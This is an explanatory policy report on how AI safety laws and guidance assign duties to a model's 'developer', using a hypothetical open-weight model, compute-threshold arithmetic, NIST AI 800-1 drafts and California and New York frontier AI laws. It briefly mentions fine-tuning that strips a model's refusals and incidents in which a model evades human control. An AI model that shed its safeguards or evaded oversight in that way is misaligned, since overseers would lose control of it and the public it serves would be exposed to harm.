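# Who counts as the "developer" of an AI model: assigning responsibility for evaluation and misuse response across the supply chain

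## The parties who shape an AI model and why the law names one of them

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that help build an AI model and put it to use. One company may supply the data, another train the model, another retrain it for a special purpose, and yet another sell the product that people see. But safety laws and official guidance tend to place their duties on a single party, which they call the "developer", the "initial developer" or the "provider". Depending on the text, that party must test the model for dangerous abilities, guard against its misuse, publish documents about it or report serious incidents. Most of these rules concern foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks. For these models, it is often unclear which company the term refers to.

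*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies relationships among about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after excluding those that rarely appear. It draws on over 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026, starting from 36 major model makers. It describes a network rather than a line, because a firm can be upstream of one partner and downstream of another, and because user data flows back into training. Its coverage is densest around the big model makers and misses private deals, so it probably undercounts the small firms that modify and resell models.

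### One model, from data to product

A hypothetical open-weight language model called Heron begins with text from a data supplier, which collects or licenses documents and may pay people to label them. The supplier knows where the material came from and can leave things out or refuse to sell more. However, it cannot take back a dataset that a customer has already used, and it may never learn which models were trained on it.

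A second company trains Heron on that text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute, measured in FLOP. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because a company can estimate it before the model is finished and outsiders can check the estimate. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the usual rule of thumb:

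training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which software cuts the text. For each token, the model first computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The calculation counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Suppose Heron has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and its maker trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give ten times as much and wrongly place Heron above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

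The rule is rough but good enough for most purposes. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found a gap of about 6% (3.8 × 10^25 against 4.06 × 10^25). A second method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. It requires no knowledge of the model's design, so a cloud company could check the figure.

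Heron's maker rents its chips from such a company. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), cloud companies could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one at scale, and measure the computing used. They can also deny a customer access to their machines. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that billing systems already record chip-hours, power draw and network use, and that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Each company also has only its own records, so if a customer splits a job among several providers, none of them sees the whole job. It is harder still to see what a model is being used for. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing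 non-model gains* (2026), when customers rent hardware to run their own models, monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing.

The training company now tests Heron, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Open weights are less than open source, because makers of open-weight models usually keep the training code and data private, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

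A company that hosts a model itself can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release for the most capable models. If the company publishes the model's weights, it loses these powers over every copy that someone downloads. Companies that release weights acknowledge this too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that attackers could retrain the company's open-weight models for harm and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

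Most people get Heron from one of two kinds of host. One kind stores the files and can set conditions for downloading or take the files down, though this doesn't affect copies already made. The other runs the model for customers and handles every request, so it can filter requests or close an account. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore expects identity checks and usage monitoring to move from the developer to distribution platforms and deployers, which it calls the main remaining levers. These measures reach only people who use the platforms, so they don't affect someone who has a downloaded copy and suitable hardware to run it.

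The next party is a downstream modifier, such as a small firm that fine-tunes Heron on medical questions. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that put its typical cost below 1% of the original training. Fine-tuning can make a model more capable. It can also remove the model's refusals, even by accident. The paper reports an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened models' safety training. The firm has Heron's weights and its own data, but not the original training data or any test results the first company kept private.

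The firm could instead use distillation, training a different model on Heron's outputs until it has similar abilities. The new model need not contain any of Heron's weights, and its training compute may be small. Under guidelines from the EU's AI Office (2025), companies should count the compute used to generate such outputs, unless the outputs are public, but not the compute used to train the parent model. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that is not counted in its total.

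An application builder then turns the medical version into a product by adding a document search, filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever a user types). Several companies may add their own instructions, and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each sees only its own. A hospital buys the product and becomes its deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. (Some authors use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model or offers it to others.) The hospital knows its patients and how a wrong answer would harm them. But it may know nothing about failures that the training company found two years earlier, and a nurse who types in a question knows less than the hospital does.

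Outside testers can enter at any point, and what they learn depends on their access. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service that looks like one component from outside but consists of a model, several filters and a queue for human review. Open weights help a tester to study Heron itself, but the software that a vendor has put around it can stay closed.

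| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Origin and content of its data | What it collects, labels or omits | Further deliveries |
| Training company | Training data, design, its own test results | The model and its built-in safeguards, until release | The release; any service it runs itself |
| Cloud company | Customer's identity; type and size of the job | Terms and amount of computing | Use of its own machines |
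| Host that stores files | Uploads and downloads | Conditions of access | New downloads from its site |
| Host that runs the model | Requests and answers, within privacy limits | Filters and usage limits | Accounts and the service |
| Downstream modifier | The weights, its own data and tests | The weights, safeguards included | Release of its own version |
| Application builder | Its own code, prompts and traffic | Tools, prompts, filters | The application |
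| Deployer | The setting and the results | Who uses the system, for what, with what human checks | Its own use |
| Outside tester | Whatever its access allows | Nothing in the product | Nothing directly; it can publish or warn |
| User | Own requests and the answers | Wording and personal settings | Own use |

### Companies and roles do not match

Each row of the table is a role, and one company can fill several. Cen and colleagues describe OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, and some cloud companies both train models and distribute applications. When one firm does nearly everything, the word "developer" causes little confusion. This was more common with older, single-purpose AI. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the developer and deployer often built such a system together for a purpose both understood,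 so both could foresee the possible harms. General-purpose models introduced more specialised roles with less clear boundaries between them.

The opposite case, in which several companies share one role, is harder for a legal definition to handle. One example is fine-tuning a model whose owner keeps the weights private. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the customer cleans and uploads its own specialist data, the owner trains the model and keeps the new version on its own machines, and the customer pays for each use. Harvey and Thomson Reuters built legal assistants on OpenAI's models with their own legal data. It is unclear whether the customer or the owner modified the model, since the customer chose the training data and may be the only party able to judge the result, while the owner ran the training and is the only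 party that holds the weights.

Classifying real cases requires conventions for settling such points. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the EU's definitions of provider and deployer but adds supplementary rules. A journalist or researcher who tests a product already on sale counts as its deployer. A company that tests its own model before release is both provider and deployer. A provider that leaks what users typed in becomes the deployer for that processing. These rules assign roles according to what a party did, so a company's role can change from one incident to the next.

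### Three questions in one word

"Developer" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Who made the model is a question about its history, and for the hospital's version of Heron, a fair answer includes at least the company that trained it and the firm that fine-tuned it.

A legislature chooses who owes a duty, and it need not base that choice on who helped make the model. A law could require a host to take down a dangerous file even if the host had no part in making it. It could also impose no duty on a data supplier whose data shaped the model.

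Courts and liability laws determine who pays for harm, mostly after it has happened. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to manufacturers of defective components and software. If the medical assistant injures a patient because of a defect in Heron itself, the claim might reach the training company, regardless of which firm had the duty to test the medical version. The paper also cites California's pending case against OpenAI as a test of how far existing laws, written for human conduct, can deal with breaches by AI agents.

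There is a practical reason to decide who must act separately from who must pay. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Compensation requires money, while the other three generally require some control over the system, or at least over its use. Ordering a company to prevent a harm it has no means of preventing achieves nothing, but a legislature can sensibly make the company pay for that harm, since this spreads the loss and gives the company a reason to choose its partners carefully.

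### Two errors

A rule that assigns duties along this chain can fail by leaving a duty with nobody. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the underlying difficulty the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies it to machine learning, where so many people and firms contribute to a system that it is very hard to identify who should answer for the harm it does. Neumann and Singh offer a hypothetical case. An employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply based on that classification, and the employer receives a formal report on a moment of ordinary stress. Each supplier can blame the others, and none of them saw all the steps.

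A rule can also place a duty on a party that cannot perform it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users, and warns that risk management suffers when the party responsible for it lacks practical control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see the same danger in putting the whole burden on any one member of the chain, because the training company does not know how others will use its model and the user may not know the model's weaknesses. They argue that it makes sense to hold a party responsible only if it has both knowledge and control.

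The obvious way to keep a duty from falling on nobody is to name one party in advance, and there are decent reasons to name the company that trained the model. Williams and colleagues call it a sensible place to start, since such companies are generally well resourced and can take effective measures. Far more parties modify models than train them. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023, more than any regulator could examine one by one. The model's maker can also apply some protections more reliably than each application builder could. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data.

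The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead makes recommendations to businesses all along the supply chain in its 2026 guidance on responsible AI. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, summarises the guidance's audience as suppliers of inputs (including finance and hardware), companies that design, develop and deploy AI, and companies that use it. This breadth suits advice, but a regulator imposing a fine needs to know which party failed to do what.

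But correcting one error can lead to the other, especially when a model's weights are open. Before release, Heron's maker has the model, the data and the power not to publish, so it can carry out a duty to test. Six months later, someone runs an altered copy on private hardware to write malicious code. An order requiring the same company to cut off that user would be clear and enforceable in theory, but the company would have no way to obey it.

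## "Initial developer" in the US guidance on misuse risk

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is a set of voluntary US guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful AI models. It comes from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025, and NIST has published no final version since. Both drafts are mainly for the "initial developers" of foundation models, but the institute never states who they are. The drafts' glossaries, which have 10 and 12 entries, explain "fine-tuning" but have no entry for "initial developer" or even "developer".

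The focus on developers goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find flaws. According to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024), NIST released the first draft at the order's 270-day deadline.

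The order also defined a dual-use foundation model. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in many contexts and performs very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks include helping a novice make a biological weapon and automating cyberattacks. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, and adding safeguards does not exempt it. The company that first builds a model therefore has to consider what later companies might do to it. But the definition describes only the model and does not specify which company counts as the initial developer.

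### The seven objectives

The institute organises its advice under seven objectives. Each has several practices, with recommendations for carrying them out and examples of the records a company could keep. These are the objectives in the second draft:

| Objective | Main practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's abilities from similar models; describe who might misuse it and how; estimate the likelihood and the harm |
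| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected abilities to protections; set aside the time and resources these need |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | Secure the weights against outside attackers and insiders |
| 4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | Test the model on relevant tasks; have red teams try to get past its safeguards |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk; assess what risk remains; change or delay the release if it is too high |
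| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse; prepare for incidents; take reports from outside; protect researchers who look for flaws |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | Publish regular reports; share methods along the supply chain; report incidents |

The second draft limits all of this to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible with existing tools. If another model or a search engine would help an attacker just as much, the new model adds little risk.

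The first draft had the same seven objectives under slightly different names, but it was stricter in places. In it, the institute asked each organisation to decide what level of misuse risk it would find unacceptable, and to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a deployment. In the second draft, the institute removed the separate practice on setting such thresholds and mentioned only modifying or delaying a deployment.

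### What the term seems to mean

The institute's reasons for focusing on initial developers are the best evidence of whom it had in mind. In the first draft, it wrote that these companies do the most to determine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how others get access to it. In the second draft, it gave three reasons. Initial developers have the most insight into the model's design, development and baseline capabilities. They can act early to reduce risk throughout the model's life, including in products that other companies build on it. They also control how the model first becomes available to others.

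Together, these reasons describe a company that designs a model, trains it and decides how to release it, as most large AI laboratories do. However, the institute gives these reasons to explain its choice of audience, not as conditions a company must meet, so it is unclear whether all three must apply for a company to count as an initial developer.

Other details in the second draft help a little. The institute recommends listing likely attackers and their methods before training the model, which only a company that trains the model or commissions its training can do. In Objective 3, by contrast, it describes unauthorised people as those "not authorized by the developer". Here the developer is whoever has the right to grant access, which may be a company that has not trained any model.

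The glossary entry for "distribution channel" covers the ways a model can reach people, including a fine-tuned version that a third party offers. So if a small firm fine-tunes Heron, the hypothetical open-weight model from the previous section, and sells the result, the institute treats the firm's version as another channel for Heron. Heron's maker remains the initial developer and should ask the firm to watch for misuse and share what it finds. The institute does not mention any amount of retraining that would make the result a new model with its own initial developer.

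### When one company builds the model and another releases it

Suppose the company that trained Heron, instead of releasing it, sells the finished model with exclusive rights to a second company, which releases it under its own name. The first company has the insight into the design and had the opportunity to act early, but the second controls the first release. The three reasons for focusing on initial developers are therefore split between two companies.

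Whether the initial developer is the builder or the buyer, it will be unable to carry out some of the practices. The builder can carry out Objective 1 and much of Objective 4, and it can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is one of the protections the institute suggests. But it cannot delay a release that the buyer controls or monitor the buyer's customers. The buyer can do both, but it gets the model too late to forecast the model's abilities before training or to change the data.

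The first draft handles this case reasonably well. In it, the institute wrote that a developer may share its influence with an outside partner, "such as a cloud service provider that leads deployment", and that these partners then have "expanded opportunities and responsibilities" for managing misuse. The buyer in the example leads deployment, so it would have expanded responsibilities even if it were not the initial developer.

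The institute dropped that passage from the second draft and wrote instead that initial developers may often share responsibility with downstream actors. The buyer would probably count as a deployer, and the institute directs deployers mainly to Objectives 5 and 6. That division is sensible as far as it goes, since the buyer controls the release and the service. It also fits with treating the builder as the initial developer. This seems the better reading of the term, because most of the early practices make sense only for the company that trains the model.

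Theft gives another reason to prefer this reading. If someone steals Heron's weights and publishes them, the builder has not controlled the first release, but it would be odd to conclude that Heron has no initial developer or that the thief is one. Control over release is therefore better understood as something initial developers usually have than as part of the definition.

The institute recommends that red teams work in a realistic deployment context, but the builder may not know whether the buyer will offer Heron through a filtered service or publish the weights, and the buyer may lack the builder's knowledge of the model. The two companies could agree in their contract who will run the test, but the second draft does not say who should run it if they haven't.

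Because the guidelines are voluntary, this uncertainty has limited consequences for now. No regulator will fine the buyer for deciding that it is not the initial developer. The uncertainty would matter much more if a law or government contract used the term without defining it.

### From one cloud partner to eight groups

In the first draft, the institute acknowledged that other parties matter but said that they were not its focus. It named downstream developers, deployers, outside evaluators, civil society organisations and government agencies, and encouraged them to share information and collaborate. The second draft has a whole section on eight groups, with examples of what each can do. For six of them, the institute also picks out the most relevant objectives:

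| Group | What it can do | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Protect the weights and other sensitive parts of the model; agree on suitable security with the developer | 3 |
| Model hosts | Set terms of service; monitor and report misuse | 6, 7 |
| Downstream modifiers, application builders and deployers | Start from the initial developer's information; manage the risks of their own deployment | All if necessary, especially 5 and 6 |
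| App stores and other distribution platforms | Set terms of service; apply safeguards to models that people can use directly; monitor and share information | 6, 7 |
| Outside evaluators and auditors | Test models; review records; help to set standards | Especially 1, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Academic and independent researchers | Develop safeguards and better measurements | Especially 1, 4 and 5 |
| Government agencies | Study classified threats; enforce the law; share information | None named |
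| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws | None named |

The second draft is clearly more useful to most of these groups, because the first contained little about the position of model hosts, for example. The change is less obviously an improvement for cloud companies. The first draft singled them out as possible deployment partners with corresponding responsibilities, while the second describes them as suppliers of computing whose main job is to keep the weights safe. A cloud company that also runs a model for customers has to recognize that it is also a deployer or a distribution platform, and gather its duties from several entries.

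The wording is also weaker in the second draft. The first draft describes deployment partners as having "responsibilities". The second includes a general statement that all these actors should adopt appropriate processes, but its entries mostly describe what each group "can" do.

The most important difficulty is in the entry for downstream modifiers. The institute recognises that their design decisions affect the risk of misuse. It suggests that they start with information from the initial developer and review all seven objectives "if necessary", with particular attention to mitigation (Objective 5) and monitoring (Objective 6). It does not highlight measurement (Objective 4) for them, although it does for outside evaluators and academic researchers.

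This omission is strange, because the modifier knows what has changed. If a firm accidentally weakens Heron's refusals while fine-tuning it on medical questions, the initial developer's test results will not show this, because the developer tested Heron before the change. Monitoring might eventually detect it, but only after people have started using the medical version.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because Objective 5 depends on Objective 4. Under Objective 5, the institute recommends that companies obtain evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, for instance by red-teaming, and estimate the remaining risk from the measurements made under Objective 4. A modifier that follows this advice carefully will test its own version, but one that reads only the entry for its own group could reasonably think the original test results are enough.

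The institute's advice on testing also addresses part of the problem. It advises companies to fine-tune their models during testing to find out how capable a determined attacker could make them, and to test them both with and without safeguards. Heron's maker can use these tests to learn what would happen if someone deliberately removed the refusals, but it cannot test every version that a well-meaning firm might produce later.

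For open-weight models, the institute accepts that the initial developer's control mostly ends at release. It suggests offering a model through an online service to observe its effects before publishing the weights. Afterward, the developer should keep a way of learning about misuse and work with hosts against versions distributed to increase misuse. Where reducing access may be impossible, the institute recommends planning how incidents will inform later models and releases. This is realistic, but it leaves no one responsible for stopping a person who already has a copy and runs it privately, unless the police or another government agency can act.

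### What commenters asked for

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement of the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST lists the main changes as fuller advice on evaluation, new appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks, more emphasis on marginal risk, better treatment of open models, and the material on the supply chain. It says model developers remain the main audience.

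The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, makes the clearest claim to have influenced the second draft. It sent a detailed response in September 2024 and says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The changes on open models are consistent with that. For example, the second draft's advice on working with hosts after publishing weights has no direct counterpart in the first. However, NIST's announcement does not link any change to a particular commenter.

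Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, called the first draft an important first step towards voluntary best practices. They particularly liked its open discussion of what nobody yet knows how to do well, such as predicting a model's abilities or testing whether its safeguards work. The institute kept and expanded this material in the second draft, with a stronger warning that safeguards are often brittle and a fuller explanation of why a model's abilities are only one part of the risk.

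Others wanted changes to the structure or coverage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in its response to the first draft that the objectives follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept the seven objectives in their original order but added a diagram that matches them to stages of the life cycle.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a mechanism to report misuse after deployment. The first draft already recommended sending verified reports to incident databases, but its advice on handling reports within a company concerned employees and contractors. The second draft extends this advice to concerns from the public. Each company would still run its own channel, with no central body receiving every report. The center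 also asked AISI to consider systems in which several AI agents interact, where misuse of one could spread to others. The main text of the second draft doesn't specifically address these systems, although they make it harder to identify a single responsible developer.

### After the second draft

On 20 January 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had prompted the guidelines. The guidelines kept part of their legal basis, because the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act, a statute that a president cannot revoke. They also kept their definition of a dual-use foundation model, because the glossary reproduces it for use in the guidelines. NIST left the consultation open until 15 March as planned.

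NIST has not finished the document since. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's later plan for a series of AI security controls would draw on "Draft NIST AI 800-1", so the agency was still using the text and still calling it a draft. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates for the center contained no later version of AI 800-1 and no announcement of a replacement.

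The center has instead worked on narrower subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until March 2026 on a draft about one kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on another draft in November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. NIST's newer documents use "SI" for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from a model. Both drafts develop methods that fall under Objective 4 of the older guidelines, and neither is a general guide to managing misuse.

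At a NIST workshop in May 2026, more than 400 participants discussed how to handle incidents involving these systems. NIST's November summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers, and users" as a future task.

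## The developer as the party that trains the model: California and New York

California and New York define the responsible party that the federal guidance leaves undefined. Both states place their duties on the "frontier developer", a person who trains a very large foundation model or starts its training. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The governor signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

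The New York State Legislature's amended text, *A. 9449*, copies California's main definitions almost word for word. California had settled on a modest law, SB 53, after its governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" for developers of the most powerful and expensive models.

### The definitions

Both laws define a foundation model much as described earlier, but also require it to be designed for general output. A foundation model is a frontier model if it was trained using more than 10^26 operations. Training Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, took 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so its maker would need about 28 times as much compute to come under either law.

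A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A laboratory with sales of $30 million is therefore large if it belongs to a retailer with sales of $2 billion. An independent laboratory with the same sales is not large, even if investors have just put $3 billion into it, because investment is not revenue and an investor without control is not an affiliate. Neither law defines control, so it could be disputed whether an investor with a large minority stake is an affiliate.

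According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's law covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. This spending test would have covered a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which the revenue test does not.

The affiliate rule applies only to revenue. Neither law has a similar rule for adding up the computing power that related companies use.

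### Who has "trained" a model?

Suppose a company designs a model and pays a contractor to run the training on rented chips. Either could claim to have trained the model. The words "initiated the training of" make it fairly clear that the company is covered, because it ordered the run, even if its own staff didn't run any of the training.

Those words do not exclude the contractor, which may also have "trained" the model and used computing power to do so. Neither law has an exception for contractors. A court would probably treat the company that controls the finished model as the developer, because a contractor that has handed the model over cannot decide how to release it. But this argument is based on the duties the laws impose on developers, and the definition would still allow both companies to be frontier developers.

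A cloud company that only rents out chips is in a safer position, because it supplies computing power for someone else to use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also excludes companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

"Initiated" also affects when the duties begin. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so strictly there is no frontier model until the run has passed that threshold. But "initiated" and "intends to use" together cover a company that has started a run and plans to exceed it. This matters for duties that can apply before release, such as California's whistleblower protections.

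New York's law contains the same words, although the Wiley summary mentions only a person who "has trained" a frontier model. A company that relied on the summary could wrongly conclude that hiring a contractor to train its model would exempt it from the law.

The definition is also clearer than the federal guidance about who the developer is when one company builds a model and another releases it. If the model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the builder is the frontier developer and the buyer, which trained nothing, is not. Selling the model counts as deploying it, because both laws define deployment broadly enough to cover giving a model to another company that will use or alter it. The builder must therefore publish a report on a product that carries the buyer's name. The buyer runs the service and can see how people use it, but it has no duties as a frontier developer.

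### When two companies share the training

Suppose Company A trains a foundation model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and Company B obtains it and trains it further with 1 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold, although neither company reached it alone.

Both laws have a sentence on later training. The count must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". (Reinforcement learning is training by reward, which companies often use to improve a model after its main run.) If one company had carried out both stages, it would clearly have to add them together. With two companies, the result depends on whose computing counts towards whose total:

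| Reading | Is A a frontier developer? | Is B a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company counts only the computing it used itself | No | No |
| A company that retrains a model also counts the computing already spent on it | No | Yes |
| B trains on A's orders, so A counts both stages | Yes | Probably not |
| A and B planned both stages together, and each counts the total | Yes | Yes |

The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", so the reading that covers neither company follows it most closely. A used 9.5 × 10^25 operations and B used 1 × 10^25, both below the 10^26 threshold. But the finished model took 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, so it would be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

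There is a reasonable argument for covering B alone. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the threshold for a frontier model, which counts the original run without specifying who must have done it. A "preceding foundation model" could easily be another company's. The California Legislature also instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes.

If A's computing counts toward B's total, the original developer's computing must also count toward the total of anyone else who modifies a model. A two-person firm that spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer. That conflicts with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that SB 1047 had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, but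 SB 53 has none.

If A hired B for the second stage, A would be the only frontier developer, because it would have initiated all the training and, through B, used all the computing power. B might still count as having trained the model, but its own share of the computing power is far below the threshold.

Both companies could be covered if they had planned the two stages together, because each would have helped to initiate the training of a model that they expected to pass 10^26. This is easier to argue under New York's law, which defines "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so A and B might count as a single frontier developer. SB 53 does not define "person". If A published its weights and B was a stranger who downloaded them, it would be hard to justify making A a frontier developer because of something B did later without A's knowledge.

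For two independent companies, the reading that covers neither seems slightly better, because the words "the person has used" should limit who is covered and the other reading would cover too many small firms. New York can settle this close question more easily than California. The RAISE Act gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services general power to make rules for carrying out the law, while SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power.

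If A and B were subsidiaries of one parent, the law would combine their revenue but would not expressly combine their computing. The parent could still be a frontier developer if it ordered both stages, because it would have initiated the training and arguably used all the computing. Splitting a run between subsidiaries is a risky way to avoid the law. If A had instead planned to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stopped early because it ran out of money, it would probably have been a frontier developer while the run continued. Once it gave up the plan, it would not have used enough computing and would no longer have intended to.

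Even a company well above the threshold might not have to publish anything when it gives a model to another company for further training, because giving a third party access does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

### Consortia and volunteers

Suppose five companies each contribute 3 × 10^25 operations to training a shared model, for a total of 1.5 × 10^26. In New York, the consortium is probably a frontier developer, either as a joint venture or as a group acting in concert. The same is probably true in California if the members have set up a company to do the training. If they have only signed an agreement, each member can point out that its own contribution is below the threshold, and a regulator would have to argue that the members initiated and used the whole run together.

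It is harder to decide whether the consortium is large. If it is a separate company with no sales and five equal owners, perhaps none of them controls it. It would then have no affiliates with revenue, even if every owner earned billions. If the developer is the group, as New York's definition allows, its revenue could be the members' combined revenue. The form of the agreement could therefore determine whether anyone has to publish a safety framework.

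New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. California has no such exemptions. New York's university exemption covers the institutions rather than the research project, so a company that joined the project would not clearly be exempt.

Volunteer computing splits the work into much smaller shares. If 60,000 people each contribute 2 × 10^21 operations from home computers, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no volunteer comes near the threshold alone. The definition works reasonably well here if an organisation chose the data, wrote the software and started the run, because that organisation initiated the training and arguably used the volunteers' computing power as a company uses rented chips.

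Defining the developer as the party that trains the model works badly if no one organises the training, for example if people download public software and coordinate among themselves. New York could treat them as a group acting in concert, but someone would still have to write the report and take responsibility for it. In California, there may be no frontier developer. The project would probably have too little revenue to count as a large developer in either state.

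### What each label requires

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

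| Party | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a basic report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents; make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | The same duties on publication, incidents and truthful statements |
| Large frontier developer, in addition | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous reporting channel | The same duties on frameworks and assessments; file a statement identifying the company and its main owners; pay a share of the office's costs |
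| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only; $1,000 a day for failing to file the statement |

The two labels carry very different duties. A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Neither law expressly requires it to test the model for catastrophic risk. If B in the example were such a developer, it would have to publish a short document, and SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

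A large frontier developer must have a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must then follow that framework. Neither law prescribes a particular test or result, so the company has a lot of freedom in what it promises. This leaves decisions about testing to the party that knows the model best, but a vague framework is easier to comply with than a detailed one.

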